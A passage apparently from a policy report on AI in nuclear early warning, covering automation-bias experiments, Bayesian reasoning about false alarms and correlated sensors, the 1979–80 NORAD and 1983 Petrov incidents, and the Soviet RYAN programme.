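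| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis | Head count that fits the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI with no earlier failure | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI with one earlier failure | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

The rate more than tripled with an AI that had always seemed reliable, but the increase was about eight people, so the effect could easily be much larger or smaller in another sample. The result also comes from a single test scenario, and 68% of participants said they had no significant relevant expertise.

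Whether the participants relied too much on the AI depends on whether they used its assessment to raise their estimate of the danger or to order a nuclear strike. The assessment supposedly came from the same 25 indicators they saw, so the AI had no extra information. But they had only about four seconds per indicator, and the AI had done well four times in a row, so raising their estimate would have been defensible. Ordering a strike is much harder to defend, because even if the 67% figure was correct, there was a one-in-three chance that no attack was coming.

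The experiment cannot fully separate these two responses, because the AI gave a probability and recommended a strike at the same time. Participants with the reliable AI did raise their own risk estimates, so they were not simply obeying the recommendation. Across the simulation, people tended to launch when they put the chance of an attack above about 61%. Anyone with that threshold who accepted the AI's 67% estimate would have launched. More than two-thirds of the group did not launch, so they must have discounted the estimate or wanted more certainty before launching.

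The thesis also had no group that received the same assessment from a human adviser, so it cannot show that people trusted the AI more than they would have trusted a person. Four good forecasts from a human analyst might have earned just as much trust. In the aircraft experiments, the difference between AI and human advice was small or inconsistent. But the trust game in the previous section found that an AI label influenced people when a human expert label did not, so it remains unclear whether people give AI advice special trust. This may hardly matter for a president, since a false warning is dangerous whatever its source, but it does matter for deciding whether AI adds a new risk or passes on an existing one.

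Participants who had seen the AI fail launched about as often as those with no AI. This suggests that seeing an AI make a mistake can restore people's willingness to judge the evidence for themselves. But the AI exaggerated the threat in both the earlier mistake and the later one, and the experiment did not test whether people would then notice an AI understating a threat.

### Soldiers who are wary of AI

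More senior officers also say that their trust in AI has limits. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the American military draws its generals and admirals from such officers. The survey used a conjoint design, in which each officer rated nine versions of a military AI technology with randomly combined features, so that Lushenko could estimate how much each feature affected trust. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

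Officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths affected trust most, and it fell to 0.47 when the technology caused the largest number. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more under international regulation than under none. Whether an adversary had adopted the same technology made no clear difference to trust.

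Lushenko argues that this contradicts claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. The survey shows that these officers had discerning opinions, but opinions are weak evidence of how much people will rely on a machine. The students in Skitka's flight simulator study knew that the aid was fallible and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

The survey is also less about high-level decisions than its title suggests. Officers imagined the army using a new technology in a large war against a peer adversary, and the technology's features included whether it operated on the ground, in the air or in space. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, an earlier account of what appears to be the same survey, describes the subject as partnering with AI "on the battlefield". Before rating the technology, the officers also knew how many civilians it would kill, which nobody knows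 when a warning arrives.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested a detailed replica of an AI military targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced by the security writer Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion in two experiments, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, the experiments compared AI recommendations with those of human analysts, and the preference for humans shrank when participants could see more of the source data.

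Preferring a human analyst is an error only if the AI is at least as reliable. Where a mistake would kill many civilians, a soldier might reasonably want a recommendation from someone who can answer questions about it. Similarly, an explanation that makes soldiers more willing to follow an AI is an improvement only if the AI is reliable enough to justify following it. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that overly simple or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely.

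The Israeli result is also hard to reconcile with the thesis. If people became warier of AI as the stakes rose, those deciding on a nuclear strike should have been the wariest, yet nearly a third followed the AI. They may have done so because they had just watched it succeed four times. Soldiers who might have to live with a wrong strike may also take the question more seriously than survey participants considering a hypothetical one.

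### What carries over to nuclear warning

The experiments show that some people give up a sound judgement when an AI disagrees with it. They do not provide a reliable rate for a nuclear warning centre, because the work there differs in ways that probably affect how often this happens.

One difference between these tasks is whether the operator can check the AI's advice. Each aircraft was either friendly or hostile, and in the easier rounds a guide was enough to tell which. A warning officer can sometimes make a similar check by comparing a satellite report with radar. An analyst who wonders whether a military exercise is cover for an attack has no check that decisive. If the cadets did well because they checked carefully, the same habit would help the officer more than the analyst.

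The participants and their experience with the system also differ from those of real warning officers. The cadets were about 23 years old on average and typically spent 12 minutes on the whole survey. A warning officer has more training and might use the same software for years. The AI in the aircraft task was wrong half the time, but participants got feedback only in practice, so they could not find this out. Useful warning software would be wrong far less often, and its operators would regularly see it succeed. Those conditions are closer to the thesis, in which four successes were enough to sway some people, and they match the conditions in which earlier research found more automation bias. Kahn and colleagues want the experiment repeated with enlisted leaders, other branches of the military and officers later in their careers.

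None of these experiments measured omission errors. In the aircraft task, participants who received no advice could not revise their answer, so the experiment could not show whether they would miss something the AI had failed to flag. The thesis tested a false alarm but not a missed attack. This is a large gap, because software that filters out false missile tracks could also filter out a real one, and an intelligence summary could leave out the report that explains an adversary's behaviour. Omissions were a serious problem for the aided students in Skitka's simulator, and a low rate of commission errors among cadets is weak evidence of how they would do on a similar test.

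Each participant also worked alone and considered one case at a time. Real warnings go through conference calls, where several people can question a report or reassure one another that it must be right. AI can also change how many decisions people face. A May 2026 Carnegie Endowment essay treats the speed and scale at which software generates targets as a separate issue from how people respond to its recommendations. An officer who considers one recommendation carefully may be less careful with the fiftieth that day.

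People could rely on AI more or less in a real crisis than in an experiment. If people follow an AI to save effort, they might work harder when millions of lives depend on the answer. Senior leaders may also be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But fear, lack of sleep and time pressure make it harder to think clearly, and a real crisis could involve thousands of indicators instead of 25. Lushenko concedes that his survey did not reproduce such conditions.

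In the aircraft experiment, people with AI advice switched their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds sometimes hid a feature that people needed to identify the aircraft, and following the advice was often sensible when they could not see the answer for themselves. The increase therefore does not necessarily mean that pressure causes over-reliance.

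## What a warning percentage means and how it is misread

A person who checks a warning carefully can still misread it by mistaking the sensor's detection rate for the probability of an attack. Suppose a sensor that detects 99% of missile attacks raises an alarm. The probability of an attack could be below 10%, because it also depends on how often the sensor raises false alarms and how likely an attack was beforehand.

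### From an alarm to a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, combines these quantities. It is simplest when probabilities are written as odds. An event with a probability of 20% has odds of 1 to 4, because it happens once for every four times it does not.

Odds of attack after the alarm = odds of attack before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The odds before the alarm come from the base rate, which is how likely an event is before new evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here, it is the chance of an alarm during an attack divided by the chance of an alarm when there is no attack.

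Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack being under way at any given check is 1 in 10,000. The sensor raises an alarm in 99% of attacks and in 1 of every 1,000 checks when there is no attack. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9,999 by this ratio gives odds of 990 to 9,999, or about 1 to 10, so the probability of an attack after an alarm is about 9%.

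Counting cases gives the same answer. In 10 million checks there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would catch 990 of them. It would also raise 9,999 false alarms in the other 9,999,000 checks. Only 990 of the 10,989 alarms would be real. An alarm is strong evidence, since it makes an attack about 900 times more likely than before. But attacks are so rare that the alarm is still probably false.

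The answer depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance of attack after one alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |

An alarm should therefore worry an officer more in a crisis than on a quiet day, even if the sensor is equally reliable in both cases. For the same reason, a mistaken belief about the adversary can make a probable false alarm look like a near-certain attack.

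### When a second alarm adds little

Suppose a second sensor with the same error rates also raises an alarm. If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the second alarm multiplies the odds by 990 again, to about 98 to 1, and raises the probability of an attack to 99%. The second sensor would repeat about 980 of the 990 real alarms but only about 10 of the 9,999 false ones.

This is why warning centres want both satellites and radar. But the calculation works only with independent confirmation, meaning that the two sources' errors have no shared cause. Suppose the second sensor still detects 99% of attacks but also raises a false alarm in half the cases where the first does, perhaps because the same software processes both signals. The second alarm then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.99 ÷ 0.5, or about 2, and the probability of an attack after both alarms is 16%.

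| How often the second sensor repeats the first one's false alarms | Chance of attack after both alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 99% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 50% | 16% |
| Always (a copy of the first) | 9% |

An AI that combines the two signals as if they were independent would report 99% in every row. Its arithmetic would be correct, but an officer who saw only the result could not tell that it rested on a false assumption.

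It is hard to prove that two sensors are independent. If each raises a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, independent sensors would both raise one only once in a million checks, so engineers would need a very large number of checks to measure how often false alarms coincide. They can learn more by looking for shared causes, such as a common power supply, communications line or piece of software.

The absence of a second warning is also evidence, and if an independent second sensor is working and detects nothing, the probability of an attack falls from 9% to about 0.1%.

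### How people misread the numbers

A warning system with "99% detection" raises an alarm in 99% of attacks. Someone who concludes that an attack is 99% likely whenever the alarm sounds has confused two probabilities that can be very different. A siren that never stopped would have a detection rate of 100%, because it would sound during every attack, but hearing it would be no evidence that an attack was under way.

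An officer who avoids this mistake can still ignore the base rate. If an alarm is 990 times more likely during an attack than otherwise, the officer might put the odds of an attack at 990 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. That is correct only if an attack was as likely as not before the alarm. The opposite mistake is to dismiss every alarm because no nuclear attack of this kind has ever happened. Two such alarms, if truly independent, would make an attack the most likely explanation even if its prior probability was only 1 in 10,000.

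People can also count one source twice. A satellite detection might appear on a display, in an AI-written summary, and in a spoken briefing. A leader who receives all three still has evidence of only one detection. If the leader treats the summary as separate evidence, the probability seems to rise from 9% to 99%, although nothing new has been detected. Provenance records guard against this by showing that all three reports come from the same satellite.

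A language model can also produce a confident-sounding conclusion even if no one has measured how often such conclusions are right. Saltini warns that these models can confidently produce incorrect outputs that their training data do not support. If a model outputs that an attack is "97% likely", the figure may come from a calculation like the one above, or it may simply be a plausible way to finish the sentence. Readers need to know which, but participants in the simulated North Korean crisis could not tell whether the AI's 67% estimate had been calculated.

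### Where to set the alarm

A sensor usually measures something continuous, such as the brightness of a heat source, and its designers choose a threshold above which it raises an alarm. With a lower threshold, the sensor misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. These invented settings show the trade-off, again with a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Threshold | Attacks missed | False alarms | Chance of attack after one alarm |
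|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 checks | 1% |
| Medium | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 checks | 9% |
| High | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 checks | 90% |

The high setting would make each alarm much more believable, but it would also miss a tenth of attacks. Hart and Goldwater described this balance as a continuing problem for the American satellites, which had to detect every launch without flooding the system with irrelevant signals.

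The right threshold depends on what action the alarm triggers. In *False Missile Alerts*, a memo to President Carter, Defense Secretary Brown (1980) explained that the United States had to raise its bombers' alert status at any sign of missiles, however unlikely, because it no longer kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air. If losing the bombers in a real attack would be 1,000 times worse than starting their engines for nothing, crews should start the engines whenever the chance of an attack exceeds about 1 in 1,000. A 9% chance is well above that threshold, but it comes nowhere near justifying a nuclear launch, which is irreversible.

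The same evidence can be enough for one action and far too little for another, but a display that shows only "attack" hides this difference. A well-founded probability is more useful because each decision can have its own threshold.

However, frequent precautions have a drawback. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo to Carter, Brown wrote that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause people to ignore a real one.

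Better technology can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, whereas moving the alarm threshold reduces one by increasing the other. Agahi describes the idea of using AI to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. If this cut false alarms from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 without missing more attacks, the chance of an attack after a single alarm would rise from 9% to 50%. But if the software cut false alarms by discarding unusual signals, and detection fell from 99% to 90%, the chance of an attack after an alarm would still be 47%, while ten times as many attacks would go undetected. Operators would notice the drop in false alarms long before anyone noticed the missed attacks.

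### Calibration without past attacks

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure it, a researcher groups the system's past statements by confidence and counts how many in each group were right. If a program labelled 1,000 tracks as 90% likely to be missiles and 900 of them were, it was well calibrated at that level. If only 600 were, it was overconfident. Calibration alone does not make a system useful. A program that always reported a 1-in-10,000 chance of attack might be perfectly calibrated without ever warning anyone.

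Nobody can run this test directly on the probability of a nuclear missile attack, because there are no past attacks to count. In the American record for 1979 and early 1980, none of the 147 possibly threatening detections was an attack. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, a statistical rule of thumb gives about 95% confidence that its rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. For 147 detections, that limit is about 2%. The record is therefore consistent with an average chance of attack per detection of 1%, or of one in a million. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such detections, all harmless, and even then the result might not hold in a crisis.

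A perfect record of dismissing false alarms has the same weakness. In March 1978 Brzezinski, the national security adviser, told President Carter in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* that there had been seven false alarms since 1960. Each time, the commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which analyses the warning data, had reported "no" confidence that the threat was real. Those reports were all correct, but a commander who always reported "no" confidence would have had the same record.

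Engineers can still check parts of the calculation by measuring how often sensors raise false alarms in peacetime and how often they detect missiles in test launches. But Messmer (2025) points out in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that there is little data from nuclear crises on which to train AI. Such crises also differ from peacetime and depend on the history of the states involved. A model that is well calibrated on ordinary intelligence questions may therefore be badly calibrated in a nuclear crisis, where calibration matters most.

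Human analysts have this problem too, since nobody can check their estimates of nuclear attack against past attacks either. A language model is at least easier to test, because researchers can ask it thousands of other questions with known answers. They can also reword a question without changing the evidence and see whether the model's estimate changes. Asking a second model is a weaker test, because two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

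### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared as a real one on American warning displays. The press blamed a training tape loaded by mistake. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the simulation came from software being used to test NORAD's computers and somehow got into the regular display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce exactly how it happened.

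The attack looked convincing because its designers meant it to. It also appeared at NORAD, Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and the Pentagon's alternate command centre, so it did not seem to be a local glitch, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. But NORAD's system automatically sent its warnings to the other centres, so the four matching displays came from one source and did not independently confirm the attack.

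Officers recognized the error by comparing the display with the sensor data. Brown described the comparison in a report to Carter, attached to a cover memo by Odom, *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The satellites were working normally but showed no launches, and the radars detected none of the 200-plus submarine-launched missiles on the display. Officers began to notice such inconsistencies within about a minute and judged the attack false in less than six.

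Accounts differ on how far the alert went. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered higher alert measures for nuclear forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown's account was secret and written at the time, so he was not trying to calm the public, but he did have an interest in reassuring the president. The sources agree that fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without him on board.

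One story from this period shows how a repeated warning can be mistaken for confirmation. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former CIA director, Brzezinski was woken at three in the morning and told that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. He asked for confirmation. In a second call he was told the number was 2,200, and he prepared to phone the president. A minute before he planned to call, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. If the first two reports came from the same faulty display, the second, though more frightening, should not have made him more confident that an attack was under way.

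The story is second-hand, and its date is disputed. The National Security Archive dates it to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980. Gates mentions exercise tapes, which fits November. The hour in the story fits the false alarm of 3 June better, and one of the displays that night showed 2,020 missiles.

The alarm of 3 June was a different kind of failure, caused by a faulty circuit. The circuit had malfunctioned briefly on 28 May, when one command centre's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and another's showed 9,000. On 3 June, the count at Strategic Air Command jumped from 2 to 200. Later, a Pentagon display showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already hit their targets, which officers had good reason to doubt because they were still alive.

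The numbers in June were erratic enough to look wrong by themselves, but the simulated attack in November was coherent, and only the sensor data showed that it wasn't real. A language model's mistakes are more likely to resemble the November alarm, because the model is built to produce coherent text. Checking whether its account makes sense will not catch an error of that kind, so the reader has to check the account against the sensor data.

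The officers in June had those data, and Brown wrote in his second memo that they knew from the start that the alarm was probably false. Yet the incident lasted 33 minutes. The blog post *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the timeline from declassified documents. NORAD judged the information false at 2:40 a.m., but at 2:49 the duty officer at the Pentagon raised the matter to a threat assessment conference, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

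Hart and Goldwater say the officer called the conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The blog post calls this "way too generous" and argues that operators gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers even though the satellites and radars contradicted it. It is hard to tell from the record which is right. The officer may have known the alarm was almost certainly false and still followed a checklist that made no allowance for that judgment.

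The second alarm, on 6 June, supports the checklist explanation. NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the fault. False missiles appeared again, but they were very weak evidence of an attack, since everyone knew the system had just produced the same error. Bomber crews started their engines anyway, because their duty officer had instructions to alert them at any indication of an attack. Afterwards, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that under most conditions they should first compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor readings.

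NORAD also changed its routine messages so that they no longer looked like attack reports filled with zeros, and it added a display of its outgoing messages. Until then, it could not see the false numbers on the other centres' screens. It built a separate $16 million facility to keep tests away from the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

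The auditors thought that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the country close to nuclear war, and the recorded actions, which were all reversible, support them. But the alarms came at fairly favourable moments. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that officials might have reacted more strongly if relations with Moscow had been at breaking point or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. In terms of Bayes' rule, a crisis would have raised the base rate, and a real test launch would have triggered the sensors whose silence had shown that the alarm was false.

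### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated one American missile launch, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the Serpukhov-15 bunker, judged the alarm false. According to Messmer, the satellite system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles.

Petrov doubted the warning of five missiles partly because his training had led him to expect hundreds in an American attack. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 1 in 100 American attacks would begin with five missiles or fewer, while half of all false alarms would show so few. A count that low would then be 50 times more likely in a false alarm than in a real attack. If the alarm alone implied a 9% chance of attack, the low count would reduce it to about 0.2%.

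This reasoning relied on an assumption about American plans. If Petrov had expected the United States to open with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders, the same count would have been much less reassuring.

He also knew that the system was new and relatively untested, and he had no confirmation from radar. This lack of confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds, because radars cannot see a missile until it rises above their horizon and would also have detected nothing in the first few minutes of a real attack. The Soviet Union had also never finished its radar network, which, according to Podvig (1994), made it depend more heavily on satellites.

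*Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Peace Magazine, 2000) quotes Petrov describing his decision as a feeling rather than a calculation: "I had a funny feeling in my gut."

Peace Magazine reports that the alert had already gone automatically to the headquarters of the general staff, so Petrov could not have kept it from his superiors. He did not try to. He called them and told them it was false. In the popular account, which Messmer's version is close to, Petrov saved the world by choosing not to report an attack.

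It is also doubtful that a different call from Petrov would have started a war. He had no launch authority and at least three levels of command above him. Soviet forces were organised mainly to survive an attack and then retaliate. Even if the general staff had believed the alarm, its strongest response would probably have been a preliminary command to ready the forces, which would not have fired before nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet territory.

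Petrov's judgement was still valuable. The system's designers were proud that a computer rather than a person decided what counted as an attack. Petrov told his superiors that the computer was wrong, even though he could not be sure. Nobody knows how they would have reacted if he had confirmed the alarm.

He could do this because he could see how many missiles the system was reporting. If an AI had combined everything into a single statement that an attack was very likely, he would have lost his best reason to doubt it, unless the AI had already taken the number into account. But the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack that began with five missiles.

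## Why the same adversary action can mean attack or fear

Petrov doubted the warning of five missiles partly because of his beliefs about American war plans, which no satellite could have given him. Sensors can show that an adversary has moved its missiles, and engineers can estimate how far those missiles can fly. An analyst who knows both facts may still not know whether the adversary is about to attack or fears an attack itself.

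### Event, capability and intent

Suppose a satellite photographs an empty missile base and, the next day, a column of mobile launchers on a forest road. An analyst could ask an AI three questions about the photographs.

| Question | Possible answer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Event: what happened? | Twelve launchers left their base overnight | Take another photograph or compare it with radar images |
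| Capability: what can the adversary do? | The missiles can reach the capital in ten minutes | Study test flights and the design of the missile |
| Intent: what does it want to do? | It plans to fire first, or it fears a strike on the base | Compare statements, intercepted messages and later behaviour; no sensor measures intent |

Researchers can test a program that counts launchers on thousands of photographs to learn how often it is right, but they can't test judgments of intent this way because they rarely learn why an adversary acted as it did. SIPRI calls questions of intent mysteries, as opposed to the puzzles that AI solves well. The adversary's leaders may not yet have decided what to do, in which case there is no answer to find. Agahi similarly argues that software may detect a single launch well but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat.

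A well-written summary can make a judgment about motive look as certain as a count. The sentence "twelve launchers have dispersed in preparation for an attack" contains both. If the count is 99% certain and the motive only 60% certain, the whole sentence has about a 59% chance of being true. A reader who has seen the program's counts prove right every day for a year may trust the motive just as much.

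In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the American political scientist Robert Jervis divided evidence about intent into signals and indices. A signal is a statement or action whose meaning depends on a shared understanding, such as a diplomatic note. A lying government can send one as easily as an honest government can. An index is behaviour that observers believe reflects what a state really can or wants to do, and that is therefore harder to fake.

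Dispersal is a good index of capability, because launchers hidden in a forest are harder to destroy, but a poor index of intent, because a state gains from hiding its launchers whether it plans to attack or fears an attack. Dispersal can also be a signal. A government might move its launchers in daylight, knowing that satellites will see them, to warn off an opponent. As Jervis pointed out, states can manipulate an index once they know that others are watching it. An adversary that knew an AI was counting its launchers could leave them at base until the last moment or send them out as a bluff.

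### Why defence looks like preparation for attack

Dispersal is an ambiguous action, one that fits two or more intentions about equally well. Such actions are common because many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones and when striking first brings an advantage. A nuclear crisis can meet both conditions. Dispersed launchers are more likely to survive an attack, but they may also be readier to fire, and each side may believe it will lose any missiles it leaves at base.

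Governments often fail to see that they are frightening others. Jervis wrote in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders tend to assume others know their intentions are peaceful, so they mistake a frightened reaction for a hostile one. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports that participants in a European Leadership Network workshop listed this habit among seven biases that matter in nuclear crises. The list also included a default assumption that adversaries act in bad faith and a tendency to plan for the worst case.

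The workshop participants also played through a simulated crisis with AI-generated inputs. They tended to trust the AI when it supported their existing views and dismiss it when it did not. These findings come from participants' reflections on a prototype in one workshop, rather than from measurements. If this pattern of confirmation bias holds, an AI's estimate of intent would mostly strengthen whatever view a commander already held.

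Mistaking one motive for the other matters because they call for opposite responses. A show of strength may deter an adversary that is planning to attack, but it will make a frightened one more afraid. The two motives can also occur together, since a government that expects a strike may decide to strike first. Reassurance could then prevent a war even though the adversary was preparing to attack.

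### Forces with two jobs

Intent is harder still to judge when the same equipment serves conventional and nuclear forces. SIPRI notes that the United States uses nuclear-capable stealth bombers for conventional strikes on ships. An adversary's analysts might correctly identify such a bomber on radar (the event) and know everything it can carry (the capability), but still not know what is in the bomb bay that day. Russia's Iskander launchers pose the same problem for Russia's adversaries. If the launchers leave their base during a conventional war, their crews could be preparing a conventional or nuclear strike, or hiding from enemy aircraft.

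In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), Barry Posen, another American political scientist, studied how a conventional war could create this confusion by itself. He considered a war between NATO and the Soviet Union in which neither side wanted to use nuclear weapons. NATO aircraft might destroy warning radars along with air defences, and NATO submarines hunting Soviet ones might sink some that carried nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders would then see their nuclear forces shrinking and might conclude that NATO was preparing to disarm them, even if no one in NATO intended to.

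An AI that monitors only the adversary would miss anything its own side did to prompt the adversary's actions. If the adversary disperses its missiles an hour after losing a radar to a strike, the loss of the radar is probably the best explanation, but the software can take it into account only if it has a record of its own side's strikes. Militaries guard that information closely, and the people who run an intelligence system may not have it.

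AI could also make adversaries more afraid. SIPRI argues that software that helps find and track missiles may leave small nuclear forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, more exposed to a first strike, though it expects large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term. A state with a small force would then have more reason to disperse it at the first sign of trouble. AI could therefore make dispersal easier to detect reliably but less informative about the state's intent.

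### A dispersal in numbers

Suppose an adversary disperses its missiles during a serious crisis. In this example, which uses invented numbers, analysts put the chance that it was planning an attack at 5% before the dispersal. The adversary would disperse its missiles with a probability of 0.9 if it were planning an attack and 0.6 if it were merely afraid, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. By Bayes' rule, the dispersal raises the chance of a planned attack from 5% to only about 7%.

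Suppose that engineers trained a model on data from peacetime years, when the adversary was not planning an attack and dispersed its missiles with a probability of only 0.05, mostly for exercises. The model starts from the same 5% prior probability of attack but uses a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18, so it estimates the probability of attack at about 49%.

| In 1,000 such crises | Real behaviour | Model's assumption |
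|---|---|---|
| Adversary plans an attack and disperses | 45 | 45 |
| Adversary is merely afraid and disperses | 570 | 48 |
| Chance of a planned attack, given a dispersal | 7% | 49% |

The satellite correctly detected the dispersal in both calculations. The results differ only because of the model's estimate of how often a frightened adversary moves its missiles. Neither more thorough testing of the satellite nor a second satellite would reveal the error, since both satellites would correctly detect the same launchers.

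A model trained only on peacetime data might start from a much lower chance of a planned attack than 5%. If it started from 1 in 10,000, its estimate after the dispersal would be only 0.2%. The estimate becomes alarming when someone updates the base rate of attack for the crisis but forgets to update how often frightened states disperse. This is an easy mistake because an officer who knows a crisis is under way will naturally think an attack is more likely, while the other figure is hidden inside the model.

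The error grows when the model uses several indicators. Suppose the adversary also moves its leaders to bunkers and cancels military leave, and each of these steps has the same probabilities as the dispersal. A model that treats the three as independent and uses its peacetime figures would put the chance of a planned attack at 99.7%. With the crisis figures, it would put the chance at 15%. Even that is too high if fear causes all three. If every state that disperses its missiles also takes the other two steps, those steps add no information and the chance remains 7%.

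The crisis figures are uncertain. If a frightened adversary would disperse its launchers with a probability of only 0.3, the estimate would be 14%. The 0.9 probability that an attacker would disperse is even less certain, because a state planning a surprise attack might keep its launchers at base to avoid giving the plan away. If such a state would disperse only half the time, dispersal would be slight evidence against an attack, and the estimate would fall to about 4%. An analyst who can see these assumptions can at least dispute them.

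### Why there are few cases to learn from

Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift when the conditions in which people use a model differ from those in its training data. Crises cause this almost by definition, because worried governments change their routines. Behaviour that was rare in peacetime becomes common, whether or not anyone is planning to attack. A model that flags unusual activity will therefore flag more of it during a crisis, when such activity is weaker evidence of an attack.

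The usual remedy is to train the model on cases like those it will face, but nuclear crises are too rare to supply many. None has ended in a nuclear attack, so the 0.9 in the example would have to come from analysts' guesses, perhaps based on their own country's war plans. War games can provide more cases, but the players' choices reflect their beliefs about the adversary, which may be wrong.

The crises that did happen also lack reliable labels. For a model to learn from a past dispersal, its training data must record whether the state was planning an attack, afraid or bluffing. The documents that might settle this are often secret for decades, and historians may still disagree after reading them.

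### Operation RYAN

The Soviet Union once tried to detect an attack in advance by watching for unusual activity. In May 1981 Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of KGB officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. They announced Operation RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". The National Security Archive (2014) describes a February 1983 telegram to the KGB's London station that listed things to watch, including possible evacuation sites, blood bank stocks and the movements of people who would decide on nuclear use. The source for the telegram is Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, and material later found in Eastern European archives supports his account.

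Schaefer, Jones and Fischer show in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, using files from the Stasi, the East German security service, that the KGB had a catalogue of 292 indicators by the mid-1980s. Some covered activity as mundane as that in the White House parking lot. The watchers were often right about events. For example, they identified the aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war. But they had no agent who could tell them what American leaders had decided. Fischer, a retired CIA officer, writes that they therefore assumed that visible departures from peacetime routine could reveal a decision to attack. The watchers, working from checklists, made the same mistake as in the dispersal example.

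Some indicators reflected how the Soviet bloc itself would prepare for war, such as stockpiling oil and slaughtering cattle in large numbers. East German officers also had to look for prominent Westerners moving suddenly into secure accommodation, while East Germany was building bunkers for its elite and practising evacuations. A Western officer with the same checklist could have concluded that East Germany was about to attack. NATO had a crisis-management system designed to warn of a Soviet attack. KGB and Stasi agents inside the alliance knew the system in detail, but it did not reassure them because they decided it could serve an attack as well as a defence.

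It is less clear how far the Soviet Union turned these observations into a score. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, described a KGB computer program called VRYAN. The program compared the strength of the two sides and was meant to warn when the Soviet Union had fallen so far behind that a pre-emptive attack might be justified. It used more than 40,000 weighted elements, according to a passage of the review in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. Fischer, by contrast, found no sign in the East German files that anyone had ranked the warning indicators or given them numerical weights.

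Both accounts could be correct if the program scored military strength while officers judged the warning signs by hand. But a program that scored strength would have measured the capability to attack, so it could have raised an alarm even if the United States had not decided to attack.

The reporting system made matters worse. Gordievsky said that KGB officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it, and that Moscow, alarmed by these reports, then asked for more. However many reports arrived, they were not independent evidence, because Moscow's own request had produced them. Some officials saw the danger. In August 1984 the KGB's Lev Shapkin told Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, that the indicators needed revising, and he worried about being deceived by false ones.

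Soviet leaders questioned what the indicators suggested. In 1981 Andropov privately told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one, and added that he might be wrong. In May 1983 Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, told the Politburo that the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without enough reason. Both men distinguished capability from intent, though Andropov had said earlier in 1983 that it was hard to tell blackmail from real preparation for war.

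### Able Archer 83

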